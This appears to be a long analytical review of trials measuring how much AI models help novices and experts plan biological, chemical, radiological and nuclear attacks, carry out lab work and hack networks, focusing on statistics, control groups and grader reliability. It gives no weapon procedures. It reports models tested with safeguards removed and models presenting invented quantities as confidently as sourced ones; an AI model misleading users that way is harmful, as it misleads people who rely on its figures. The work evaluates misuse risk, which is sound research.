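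Neither kind of evidence shows how often a novice would succeed. A case chosen because the person succeeded leaves out the people who tried something similar and failed. In the dialogues, Brent and McKelvey asked the questions and assessed the answers themselves, and nobody tested the instructions in a laboratory. Brent and McKelvey posted a first version of their paper on 12 June 2025, two weeks before the Active Site trial began, so they could not have taken its results into account.

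The trial makes Brent and McKelvey's conclusion harder to accept as it stands, because newer models than the ones they tested gave novices wrong advice on a step that needed no manual skill. The two findings are compatible if the quality of a model's answers depends heavily on who is asking. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models of mid-2025 handled low-quality prompts badly, so an expert and a beginner could ask the same model about the same problem and get answers of very different quality. If that explains the difference, Brent and McKelvey were right that a model could state the relevant knowledge, but wrong to infer that an untrained person would obtain it from the model.

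AI companies' tests can add to the confusion about tacit knowledge. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a multiple-choice test of "tacit knowledge and troubleshooting", with questions meant to be obscure to anyone outside the field or without hands-on experience. All the models compared scored above 63%, the 80th-percentile score among experts with doctorates, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. Somebody must already have put the knowledge into words to write a question with a correct option, so the test covers weak tacit knowledge, and a high score is no evidence that a model can teach manual skill.

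### Would newer models have helped?

Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found in the transcripts, and that these models cope much better with poor prompts. Their evidence is that the 2026 models give more accurate advice than those of mid-2025. No new group of novices acted on the better advice, and the researchers conclude only that future studies "could find greater uplift".

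That newer models cope better with poor prompts may matter more than that they answer more accurately. A model that needs a precise question is of limited use to someone who doesn't know how to write one. If newer models can work out what a confused beginner is trying to do, the user's inexperience becomes less of an obstacle. Benchmarks with carefully written questions would not have shown this improvement.

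The claim is plausible for this step because the choice has a definite right answer that follows from information the participants already had, and models have improved quickly on problems like that. SecureBio is less sure about tasks that a model has to carry out as an agent. It calls GPT-5.5's results on those tasks strong but less conclusive than the model's scores on knowledge tests, which beat those of experts.

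Other laboratory decisions are less clear-cut. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a test from the company Gamow Labs that is unrelated to LAB-Bench, gave agents the records of 20 real research projects up to the point where the scientists had to decide what to do next, and the agents had to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the marking criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one.

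That score probably makes the models look worse than they are. The company reworked any task that proved too easy, and it marked agents against what the laboratory had decided, so a different but sensible plan could lose marks. The tasks also come from professional drug discovery and genomics, and are harder than anything the novices attempted. More relevant here, a one-sentence hint was enough to show that the agents had the necessary knowledge. A scientist can often supply such a hint but a novice usually can't, so a model may still give more help to people who need it less.

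*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a RAND report by Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), is only marginally relevant here. It tested seven AI models on their use of biology software, with no novices and no laboratory work. Many of the models scored around 80% when asked which software suits a given function, but all of them did worse when the same kind of question was set in a realistic scenario. Prompts with more biological detail, meant to imitate a more knowledgeable user, didn't reliably improve the agents' work with the software, and results sometimes got worse. This is a small reason not to assume that better prompts always produce better answers, but it doesn't help decide whether advice or manual skill held back the people in the trial.

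SecureBio also has a position in this dispute. Nelly Mak is an author of both the October essay and the November reanalysis, which supports the essay's argument. The notebook counts are specific enough for others to check, so they deserve more trust than the interpretation. It would help if independent researchers applied the same rule to both groups' notebooks, ideally without knowing who had used AI.

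### What only a new trial can settle

Correct advice helps only if the novice accepts it, understands it and carries it out. In the benchmark study, novices often did worse than the models they were using, so people don't always act on a good answer when they get one. A better first reply also changes the rest of the conversation in ways that old transcripts don't record. The person asks different questions, reaches later stages sooner and may meet obstacles that hardly anyone reached in 2025.

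Researchers could test part of the claim cheaply, because the computational step has a known answer and needs no laboratory. They could randomly assign novices to a model from 2025 or one from 2026 and count how many choose correctly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this kind, in which participants had eight hours to make a piece of AI training code run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight. The figure can't be applied to biology, but the method isolates the effect of a better model, because everyone does the same task and the models are assigned at random.

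Separating the effect of advice from that of manual skill would require another laboratory study. The most direct design would give half of the participants the correct choice of materials and method on paper and leave the other half to find it with a model. The difference in completion rates would show how much wrong choices reduce success, without being distorted by abler people choosing better. If the correct answer raised success from 16% to 32%, about 110 people per group would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it raised success only to 23%, because most of those who chose wrongly would have failed at the bench anyway, the study would need around 500 per group, several times as many people as Active Site recruited.

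## Weapons plans scored by experts

Researchers can't test a weapons plan in the lab, so they ask participants to write one and specialists to judge how likely it is to work. Participants have between a few hours and a few days, with either AI or ordinary internet search. In the better studies, the specialists don't know which participants had AI.

The largest study of this kind found clear uplift in only one of four domains, radiological weapons. It found the least uplift in biology, although AI had greatly improved novices' answers to biology questions. Both findings depend on how well experts can judge plans that no one will carry out, and the evidence suggests their judgments are rough.

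### The Amazon and Nemesys study

Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, published the study in July 2026. They invited more than 7,000 people, of whom over 2,000 registered. They report 527 participants, though the group sizes in their table add up to 531. They excluded complete beginners from most domains because they thought beginners couldn't act on a model's guidance. They also excluded people with substantial training, who might not need that guidance.

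All participants in a domain received the same fictional assignment and filled in a form with a section for each stage of the plan. The researchers divided participants into three groups.

| Group | First day (six hours) | Second day (four hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Control only | Wrote a plan with internet search | Did not take part |
| AI only | Wrote a plan with the AI model | Did not take part |
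| Crossover | Wrote a plan with internet search | Revised the same plan with the AI model |

This design separates two kinds of help. The researchers measured help with a new plan, which they call generative uplift, by comparing the AI-only group's plans with everyone else's first-day plans. In biology, they compared 49 plans written with AI to 90 written without it. They measured help with an existing plan, or revisionist uplift, by comparing each crossover participant's second-day plan with the same person's first draft. In at least one domain, scores rose significantly in one comparison and fell significantly in the other.

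The comparison of drafts has no proper control, however, because nobody spent a second day revising a plan without AI. Crossover participants had four extra hours as well as the model. Most people can improve a draft in four hours, so any gain on revised plans combines the effect of AI with the effect of more time.

The researchers recruited 67 experts to grade the plans. About half were scientists and engineers, who rated the accuracy and completeness of each stage and estimated its chance of success. The other half were operational experts from fields such as terrorism research, intelligence and policing, who estimated whether an attacker could manage the non-scientific parts of each stage without being caught. Both groups also estimated the whole plan's chance of success. At least two experts from each group graded every plan, and the researchers brought in one or two more when ratings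 were far apart, so each plan received four to six ratings.

To stop the experts from guessing who had used AI, facilitators made everyone write in the same first-person style and removed telltale phrases, such as references to the model's output.

### A strict rule for uplift

Gupta and colleagues counted a gain as material uplift only if it was statistically significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction and equal to at least 10% of the scale. The correction sets a stricter standard for each test when researchers run many of them. The 10% threshold means one point on an 11-point scale or 10 percentage points on an estimated probability. Both conditions had to hold for new plans and for revised ones.

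Because of that last requirement, extra time on the second day couldn't produce a finding of uplift by itself. But the rule could easily miss a moderate benefit. Suppose AI improved new biology plans by one point, scores within each group had a standard deviation of two points, and the correction covered 20 tests. The study would have had only about a 40% chance of finding the gain significant, even before the researchers looked at revised plans. If the true gain were 1.5 points, the chance would be almost 90%. A finding of no uplift under this rule is therefore good evidence against a large gain but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

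The table gives the results by domain. The last two columns show the experts' average estimate, for plans written or revised with AI, of the chance that the weapon would reach its intended point of use. (In the nuclear domain, the estimates concern delivery of material.)

| Domain | Participants | Material uplift | Model's advice rated expert-level | Chance of delivery, technical experts | Chance of delivery, operational experts |
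|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 137 | No | 69% | 11% | 23% |
| Biological | 139 | No | 19% | 7% | 25% |
| Radiological | 120 | Yes | 68% | 23% | 25% |
| Nuclear | 135 | No | 26% | 8% | 14% |

Radiological plans improved mainly in their technical content, and most clearly when participants wrote them with AI from the start. The researchers describe this result as slightly above the threshold. They don't know why the model helped more here than elsewhere, and made finding out their top priority for further work. The radiological AI-only group had 35 people, compared with 42 and 43 in the other two groups. If weaker planners were more likely to drop out when they had AI, the remaining plans would exaggerate the benefit.

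AI did not improve the science in the chemical weapons plans. Their operational scores rose when people revised them, but the extra four hours could explain the increase. The biological and nuclear domains showed no material uplift of any kind.

The chemical plans also show that rating a model's advice is a poor substitute for comparing the people who use it with a control group. Experts rated 69% of the chemical advice they assessed as at least as good as teaching from someone with a doctorate. The figure for radiological advice was almost identical, so a company that looked only at the model's answers would have judged the two domains equally worrying. But people with AI produced materially better plans only in the radiological domain. Perhaps the control group could find equally good chemistry information online, or perhaps participants didn't use what the model told them.

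The study tested a version of the model that Amazon had not yet released. Afterward, the company trained the model on examples aimed at the areas where it had helped and updated its content filter. Gupta and colleagues then retested it under the same rule and report that it no longer exceeded the threshold. They don't give the new scores, so it is unclear whether the radiological gain disappeared or only fell below the threshold. The published result describes a model that ordinary users could not obtain in that form.

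### Earlier trials with smaller groups

The first trials of this kind used models from 2023 and found little uplift. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND had 15 teams plan biological attacks, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. Gupta and colleagues quote a P value of 0.64 for the difference in the plans' viability, which is far from significant.

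With 15 teams, a non-significant result was almost certain unless the models had greatly improved the plans. If the teams had been split evenly into two groups, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations, and 0.8 is conventionally considered large. The study is decent evidence that the models of 2023 didn't turn poor plans into good ones, but it provides little evidence about smaller benefits.

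OpenAI ran a larger trial the same year with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of the participants had GPT-4 and the internet, and half had only the internet. On a 10-point scale, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students. Neither gain was significant after correction for multiple tests, and Chan and colleagues describe the uplift as mild at most. Both gains would also have been too small to count under Amazon's later rule.

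In 2025, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), the control group had basic internet resources, while the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. The institute listed such a trial for only one of the seven AI companies it reviewed.

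People using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and people using the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. These ratios compare average scores, not the number of people who wrote a workable plan. Each group had no more than ten people, so one or two unusually good plans could change the ratios considerably.

Anthropic released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because, according to its *System card* (2025), it couldn't rule out the level of uplift at which its policy calls for stronger protection. This trial was one of several tests behind that decision. Treating an uncertain result as a reason for caution seems sensible when the harm could be so great. But Amazon used a different standard of proof, which matters when comparing the two companies' conclusions.

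### Protocols instead of whole attacks

The UK AI Security Institute found a large gain for non-experts on a narrower writing task, which was to write laboratory protocols (step-by-step instructions) for recovering a virus. In the study, described in the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher with AI than with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

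The odds ratio does not give the success rates in either group. If 10% of the control group wrote a feasible protocol, an odds ratio of 4.7 would mean that about 34% of the AI group did. If the control group's rate was 1%, the AI group's would be under 5%.

This finding is compatible with Amazon's result for biology, though the two seem to conflict. The institute counts a protocol as infeasible if it scores below five on a 10-point scale, because it then lacks at least one essential component. A small rise in the average score can bring many protocols up to five. For example, if control scores averaged 3.5 with a standard deviation of one, about 7% of protocols would reach five. Raising every score by 0.8 points would bring that to 24%, an odds ratio of about 4.5. But a gain of 0.8 points is less than 10% of the scale, so it would not count under Amazon's rule.

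The tasks also differed. A protocol covers one laboratory procedure, and a model can gather and organize the published methods for it. Amazon's participants had to plan an entire operation, including parts on which the scientific literature offers little guidance. AI could easily help more with writing a protocol than with planning a whole operation.

The institute checked its scale by having staff try selected protocols in a laboratory to see whether they worked. No study of whole attacks can make this kind of check. The protocols it describes testing came from AI models, so the check supports the scale more than it supports any particular novice's score. It also shows whether someone competent can follow the instructions, but the person who wrote them may not be able to.

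### High scores with fatal errors

A plan can earn most of the available points and still be certain to fail. A 2026 trial in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview illustrates this best because its graders counted fatal errors separately. The participants were biologists with doctorate-level training but no background in weapons. The trial therefore doesn't measure how AI affects novices' performance, though the same scoring problem applies to novices' plans.

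Participants had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult but published virology procedure. Six had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview without its safeguards. Graders used a 96-point rubric that included 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail.

The average scores usually quoted are 0.64 of the available points for people with Mythos Preview and 0.37 for the control group, which had only the internet. An online summary of the system card, *Section 2*, gives 0.27 for the control group. The figures may differ because the chart also includes an older control group from a trial of Claude Opus 4.5. By either figure, people with the model scored much higher, and Anthropic reports that the difference was statistically significant.

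Although the people using Mythos Preview earned nearly two-thirds of the points, none of them produced a protocol that would work. Their protocols contained an average of 4.3 critical failures. The best one had two, the same as the best protocol written with Opus 4.6, and all but two of the protocols had at least four.

Protocols failed an average of 4.3 of the 18 checks, so they passed a given check about 76% of the time. If the checks were independent, fewer than one protocol in 100 would pass them all. Anthropic had decided in advance to treat an average below 1.8 failures as notable. Even at 1.8 failures, under the same assumption, only about 15% of protocols would be free of fatal errors.

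The same arithmetic is a reason for caution about future models. Correcting the last four errors might add only a few points to a score out of 96, but it would make a useless protocol workable. Average scores could therefore rise slowly while the number of usable plans rises quickly. An expert could also correct some of these errors quickly, whereas a novice might not know they were there.

Mythos Preview did about as well by itself as biologists did with its help. In five runs as an agent, it averaged 4.0 critical failures, which put its protocols in the middle or upper half of theirs. As in the benchmark study, the person added little to the final score.

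#### Larger plans

In a second trial with the same model, ten biologists spent up to 16 hours on a plan for a biological catastrophe. Several outside experts graded each plan. They did not judge any plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed, and they found technical gaps in even the best ones. Sometimes a participant proposed an unworkable idea and the model developed it in detail without objecting.

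This trial had no control group, so the graders had to estimate how much the model had contributed from the finished plan alone. They could not do this reliably, because a knowledgeable author using a poor model might produce much the same plan as a novice using a good one. The trial is therefore much stronger evidence that the plans were flawed than it is about uplift.

By June 2026, Anthropic had switched to teams. It tested Claude Mythos 5 with five teams, each made up of a biologist, an operations specialist and an experienced user of language models. The participants reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of the task, but every plan had critical gaps. In a separate exercise, seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift over the control group, but three people are too few for a reliable estimate of its size. The chemists also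 warned that the model presented invented quantities as confidently as sourced ones, and that the only way to tell them apart was to recalculate them.

### Beam and the missing control group

Reflection AI, which develops open-weight models, ran a trial with people much closer to complete beginners. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 20 participants with no education in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. They had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a virus in a laboratory, using only the AI model assigned to them. Ten used a pre-release version of Beam, the company's first model, ten used Kimi K3, a rival open-weight model, and none worked without AI.

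Anyone could already download Kimi K3, so Reflection wanted to know whether Beam would help a novice more than Kimi K3 did. The design fits that question, but it can't show how much either model helps compared with ordinary tools.

The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. But nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3, so the median in both groups was zero. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, and without that person the group's average would have been about 1.1.

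Reflection AI acknowledges that the difference is not statistically significant, but concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The data don't support this, because the trial had a severe floor effect and no control group to measure uplift against. A more reasonable conclusion is that most people with no scientific education made no real progress in five hours, even with a capable model.

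The score of 56 deserves more attention than the averages, because someone without a scientific education apparently earned that substantial score in an afternoon. The plan may still have contained fatal errors like those in the Mythos Preview trial, or the grader may have been generous. Only one expert scored each plan, so a second opinion on this one would have been an easy and useful check. The designers responsibly left several key items out of the rubric because a complete list might have been hazardous. Even a perfect score would therefore not have shown that a plan was complete.

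### How well can experts judge a plan?

#### Disagreement

Experts with different backgrounds can score the same plans very differently. In the Amazon study, technical and operational experts both estimated the chance that a whole plan would succeed. For biological plans made with AI, the technical experts put the chance of mass casualties at 2.6% on average, while the operational experts put it at 19.6%, most likely because they couldn't see what was wrong with the science. Gupta and colleagues used the lower of the two averages, which seems right for a plan that needs both the science and the operation to work.

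The researchers asked for another rating only when two experts' scores were at least three points apart on the 11-point scale, or 30 percentage points apart on a probability. Two experts could therefore differ by two points, twice the gain that would count as material uplift, without triggering another rating.

Disagreement between graders matters less when comparing groups. Averaging over dozens of plans removes much of the random disagreement, and a harsh grader who sees plans from both groups lowers both groups' scores. Disagreement is a much bigger problem when a conclusion rests on a few experts. Anthropic reports in a later system card that, of three chemistry experts who assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, two rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's and the third gave it zero out of four.

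*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique of that system card, argues that the company based its judgment too heavily on subjective scores from a few experts, possibly fewer than ten. With so few graders, the choice of experts could change the result. The reviewers agree that the model probably falls short of the company's threshold for helping to create new kinds of weapon, but they object that no independent party checked the biological and chemical evidence, although outsiders had reviewed other risks.

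#### Accuracy

Experts could agree with each other and still be wrong. Gupta and colleagues compared the estimates with records of past attempts. Chemical plans fell short of the benchmark for delivering a weapon but exceeded the benchmark for causing mass casualties, even though a plan can't cause mass casualties without delivering the weapon. The technical experts had given both outcomes the same average probability, 11%, as if any successful delivery would cause mass casualties. In the historical records, 11 of 214 actual uses caused mass casualties.

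Real attackers may often have had smaller aims than the study's fictional attacker, so the experts were not necessarily wrong by that much. But the experts probably found it hard to distinguish degrees of success in a plan they could only read. Forecasters had a similar problem with the Active Site trial and greatly overestimated how many novices would finish.

Another difficulty is that experts in the Amazon study had to rate each stage as if all the earlier ones had succeeded. This keeps one early mistake from ruining every later score, so researchers can see which stages AI helps with. But a plan can score respectably at every stage and still be hopeless, because the chances of failure accumulate and a single impossible stage makes the whole plan fail.

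#### Polish and detail

Amazon's form and common style reduced the risk that experts would mistake fluent writing for a feasible plan. The researchers also told the experts not to penalize short notes if they were fairly sure that the participant could have supplied the details. That instruction helps people who write briefly, but experts then have to guess whether a participant knew the missing details. They might assume so when the notes are confident because they were copied from a model, but not when a control group participant's notes are hesitant.

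Rubrics that list specific items reduce the influence of style, but they can give points for detail whether or not it is useful. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 scored slightly lower than older models on one automated virology task, 0.77 compared with 0.81 and 0.82. The company attributes this to shorter answers that left out small steps on the rubric, and doesn't believe the model is less capable than the older ones. If so, a model could score higher by writing longer answers without being more useful. In a trial with people, the AI group could likewise gain points through longer answers, because the control group had to type everything itself.

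Blind grading can't solve this problem, because experts still see the length and confidence that AI gave a plan. None of these trials reports asking the graders to guess which plans came from the AI group. That would be easy, and correct guesses far more often than chance would show that the blinding had partly failed.

#### Hidden mistakes

Only a specialist would notice some of the errors that matter most. In an exercise on protecting crops, Anthropic paired five biologists with experienced users of Mythos 5.1. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which submissions came from specialists.

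Anthropic concludes that AI largely closed the gap in expertise. That may be true, and it is consistent with an earlier round with Mythos 5, in which two of the three generalist teams outscored every specialist team. But the submissions would also be hard to tell apart if the graders missed subtle flaws. The specialists noticed a conflict between two parts of the design that the model never mentioned. Anthropic also observed that users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its mistakes, while others carried them into their plans.

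This is a particular concern for studies of novices, who can't remove the model's mistakes before the plan reaches the graders. The AI group's plans may therefore contain plausible errors that the control group would never have thought of, and if graders miss them, the study overstates uplift. Anthropic reports that one of the experts who tested Mythos Preview raised a related doubt. Several testers felt that the model helped most in the fields they knew least about, but those were also the fields where they were least able to recognize its errors.

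#### Checking the graders

Researchers could test expert judgment without testing any weapon. They could ask experts to grade written plans for harmless laboratory procedures, then have other people follow those plans and count how many succeed. They could also include plans with an error known to make the procedure fail and see how often the experts find it. If the grades matched the outcomes, experts' grades of plans in hazardous biology would deserve more trust.

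Such a test would cover only the science. Estimates of whether an attacker could obtain materials or avoid the police would still be much harder to check. In the Amazon study, the operational experts usually rated an attacker's chances higher than the other experts did.

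## Comparing controls and effect sizes across the studies

The best-known results on non-experts are an 18-point gain in cyberattacks, a fourfold gain on biology questions, almost no change in completed laboratory work, and a gain of at least a tenth of the scale on radiological weapons plans. These figures aren't directly comparable because the studies measured different outcomes and compared AI with different alternatives.

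The table covers the largest trial in each domain. Aguirre and colleagues studied computer attacks, Zhang and colleagues studied biology questions, Hong and colleagues studied laboratory work, and Gupta and colleagues studied weapons plans.

| | Computer attacks | Biology questions | Laboratory work | Weapons plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 157, from novices to technical people | 57 with little or no experience of complex biology | 153 with at most two weeks of hands-on experience | 527, most with some basic training |
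| AI models | August 2025 and earlier | First half of 2025 | Mostly June 2025 and earlier | Unreleased Amazon model (published July 2026) |
| Control group | No AI | Internet, with AI forbidden | Internet, with AI blocked | Internet search |
| Guardrails | On | On | Safety filters off | Tested before Amazon added safeguards |
| Time allowed | 8 hours | 1.5 to 13 hours per task | 39 four-hour sessions over 8 weeks | 6 hours to write a plan, 4 to revise one |
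| Endpoint | Finishing an attack chain | Correct answers | Finishing three core tasks | Quality and estimated success of a plan |
| Scoring | Automatic check | Answer key or marking criteria | Instruments | Experts who didn't know who had AI |
| Effect (95% interval) | 18 points for novices on the easiest chain (illustrative: −2 to 38) | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) | Core tasks: −1.4 points (−9.9 to 6.9); cell culture alone: 13.6 points (−1.8 to 28.1) | At least 10% of the scale, in the radiological domain only |

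The interval for computer attacks assumes that half the participants were novices and that 20% of the novices without AI finished the chain.

The time limits alone could change the results. If everyone would eventually finish a task but people with AI would finish sooner, a short trial would show a large uplift and a long one would show none. In the laboratory trial, the AI group reached a 50% success rate at cell culture two weeks before the control group did, so the measured gain depended partly on when the trial ended.

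### Converting the effects

The 4.16 that Zhang and colleagues report is an odds ratio. Novices in their study were right about 5% of the time without AI and just over 17% with it, which gives a difference of 12 percentage points, a risk ratio of 3.4 and an odds ratio of about 3.9. Rounding can explain the gap between 3.9 and 4.16, since rates of 5% and 18% would give 4.17. A reader who took 4.16 for a risk ratio would expect novices with AI to be right about 21% of the time.

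The same paper describes a roughly fourfold increase on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, but this figure is a ratio of scores. The odds ratio on that test is about 6, so the paper's two similar-looking figures describe gains of different sizes.

| Result | Control group | AI group | Percentage-point difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions, all benchmarks (adjusted) | 5% | 17% | 12 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
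| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| Laboratory, cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.6 | 1.25 | 1.79 |
| Laboratory, core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Reaching an internal network with an agent | 15% | 65% | 50 | 4.3 | 10.5 |

(The last row comes from the experiment by Yu and colleagues, who did not recruit novices.)

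AI raised the success rate by slightly more percentage points in cell culture than on the biology questions, but the risk ratio for success was far lower in cell culture. That ratio could not have exceeded 1.81 even if everyone with AI had succeeded, because more than half of the control group succeeded. The relative reduction in failures was again larger in cell culture, at 30% compared with 13% on the biology questions.

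Whether the two results conflict depends on the scale used to compare them. With the control group's accuracy held at 5%, the interval for the biology questions corresponds to a gain of 7 to 22 percentage points, or a risk ratio of 2.4 to 5.3. For cell culture, the interval is −2 to 28 points for the gain and 0.97 to 1.62 for the risk ratio. The biology-question interval lies inside the cell-culture interval when both are measured in points, but the two don't overlap when measured as risk ratios.

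The core laboratory sequence is more comparable to the biology questions, because the control groups had similar success rates (6.6% and 5%). AI helped much less in the laboratory on every scale. By a rough calculation, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if the true risk ratios were equal, so the difference in AI's effect is probably real. But the laboratory sequence was much longer as well as more physical, so the comparison doesn't identify the cause.

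The percentages also measure different things. A 13.6-point gain in the laboratory trial means that about 14 more people in every 100 succeeded, while a 12-point gain in the benchmark study means 12 more correct answers in every 100. The benchmark gain could come from everyone improving a little or a few people improving a lot, which would have different implications for misuse.

The 18-point gain in computer attacks can't be converted to a risk ratio without the underlying success rates. The ratio would be 2.8 if 10% of novices succeeded without AI, but only about 1.4 if half of them did.

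Scores for weapons plans are even harder to compare with the other results. For example, Anthropic's figure of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 is a ratio of average scores. If average scores rose from 20 to 50 out of 100, the ratio would be 2.5, even if no plan in either group would work.

Such a ratio also depends on where the scale starts. A rise from 2 to 4 on a scale of 0 to 10 doubles the score. If the researchers had numbered the same scale from 1 to 11, the scores would be 3 and 5, and the ratio would fall to 1.67. Gupta and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring gains as a share of the whole scale.

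### What researchers compare AI with

Measured uplift depends as much on the tools available to the control group as on those available to the AI group. If the control group has neither AI nor the web, the estimate includes gains that participants could have made with a search engine alone. Aguirre and colleagues describe their control groups as having no AI access. If those participants also had no browser, the 18-point uplift would overstate the gain over ordinary tools.

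The difference could be large. On the longest task in the benchmark study, researchers gave every participant the key paper, and AI no longer produced a measurable gain.

A control group with internet access but no AI best matches the usual definition of uplift, but other study rules can still bias the estimate. Hong and colleagues stopped both groups from asking other people for help, so the AI group could ask a model questions while the control group had nobody to ask. This probably inflates uplift compared with a setting where beginners can ask strangers for help. The pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* had the opposite bias, because experts gave hints to anyone who got stuck.

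Blocking AI for the control group also means that the measured uplift includes help that earlier models already provided. To isolate what a new model adds, researchers have to give the control group an older model. Suppose 10% of novices succeed with only the internet, 30% with last year's model and 35% with the new one. The new model's uplift is 25 percentage points over the internet but only 5 over the older model, and the risk ratio drops from 3.5 to 1.17.

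Reflection AI used another model as the control when it compared Beam with Kimi K3, unlike the four trials in the table. This design makes uplift look smaller, and the estimate can be negative even when both models help a great deal. It suits a company deciding whether one release would make matters worse, but it is a poor measure of the total uplift from AI. If five successive models each added 5 points, each could look harmless, even though novices would end up 25 points ahead of where they started.

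### AI use, leakage and refusals

Some control participants may secretly use AI, which makes uplift look smaller. Suppose AI raises success from 10% to 20%, but one in five control participants uses it as effectively as the AI group does. The control group's success rate rises to 12%, so researchers measure a gain of 8 points instead of 10 and a risk ratio of 1.67 instead of 2.

The laboratory trial apparently had no leakage on this scale. Even if the 11 control participants who admitted to using AI or didn't answer the question had all used it as fully as the AI group, the true gain in cell culture would be about 16 points instead of 13.6. Leakage also can't explain why the AI group did slightly worse on the core sequence, because it can shrink a benefit but not reverse it.

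The benchmark study had weaker protection, and if control participants did cheat, the already large gain on biology questions is an underestimate.

The reverse problem is people in the AI group who don't use AI. Two of the 77 people in the laboratory trial's AI group left within 48 hours without opening the tools, and some others barely used them. Hong and colleagues rightly kept them in the main analysis, since removing them would have undone the random assignment. The result is therefore the effect of offering AI to novices. If AI helps, this is smaller than the effect of using it.

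Refusals also reduce measured uplift. Half of the AI group in the computer-attack trial encountered refusals, and about a fifth needed three or more follow-ups. If AI gave no benefit to that fifth and the full benefit to everyone else, novices would have gained 22.5 points without refusals instead of 18. If it gave no benefit to anyone who encountered a refusal, the gain without refusals would have been 36 points. These are only rough bounds based on guesses about how much benefit was lost, but they show that guardrails could account for a large part of the difference between two studies.

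The laboratory trial had its safety filters off, so a direct comparison makes AI look relatively less useful for computer attacks than it was. However, guardrails don't always get in the way when they are on. Participants in the benchmark study rarely complained about them, and models seldom refused in *Script Kiddie Uplift*, a study of computer attacks ("script kiddie" is slang for an unskilled attacker who relies on other people's code). Researchers would need to report how often refusals stopped someone from making progress, because this can't be determined from whether the guardrails were on or off.

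### How steps combine

A benchmark question requires one correct answer, while the attack chains and the core laboratory sequence required success at several stages. If a project has five independent steps and novices have a 60% chance of completing each one, about 8% of them finish. If AI raises the chance at each step to 70%, a relative gain of one-sixth, about 17% finish, which is more than double.

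Suppose one of the five steps has a 10% success rate with or without AI, while AI still raises the other four from 60% to 70%. The chance of completing all five steps then rises from 1.3% to 2.4%, which is almost double but a gain of only about 1 percentage point. A trial would need more than 2,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain, compared with about 200 if AI helped with all five steps.

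AI would increase completion far more if it helped with the hard step. If it raised the success rate on that step from 10% to 60% and the others stayed at 60%, completion would rise from 1.3% to 8%. Aguirre and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers concentrate on bottlenecks, where a little more help could quickly increase the number of successful attacks. An average over many tasks can hide whether AI helps with the bottleneck. In the laboratory trial, AI appeared to help with cell culture but not with cloning, and cloning was the only task that kept ten people in the AI group from completing the core sequence.

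The example assumes that success at one step is unrelated to success at the next, which is rarely true. Suppose half of the novices have a 90% chance at every step and the other half have a 30% chance. The average at the first step is still 60%, but about 30% of the group finishes instead of 8%, nearly all of them from the more capable half. Multiplying average success rates can greatly underestimate how many people complete a project. It can also misestimate uplift, because the true uplift depends on whether AI helps people who were already close to finishing or those who had little chance.

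### Does AI help people start more than finish?

In both the computer-attack trial and the laboratory trial, AI seemed to help novices more with early progress than with completion. Novices in the computer-attack trial gained most on the opening questions of each chain. In the laboratory trial, the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps but not in completing the core sequence. If this pattern came from how novices use AI, it might also hold in other hazardous domains.

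*Script Kiddie Uplift* adds evidence that AI helps novices make progress. In 101 attempts at eight tasks by 38 novices, those with AI-written code got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71), and they completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. Because the interval excludes zero, this is clearer evidence of partial progress than either of the larger trials produced. But the gain could come from help at the beginning, at the end or throughout, so it doesn't show that AI helps more with starting.

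#### Where the laboratory lead disappeared

More than half of each group succeeded at the cell culture task, so it is a useful test of whether AI affects completion. The AI group's lead grew from 10.9 points at the intermediate milestone to 13.6 points at completion.

The next table tracks the people who reached the milestone in three laboratory tasks. It excludes virus production because that task's milestone was not a true earlier stage.

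| Task | Control group: finished after reaching milestone | AI group: finished after reaching milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 42 of 49 (86%) | 53 of 58 (91%) |
| Molecular cloning | 14 of 18 (78%) | 12 of 22 (55%) |
| RNA measurement | 5 of 7 (71%) | 8 of 14 (57%) |

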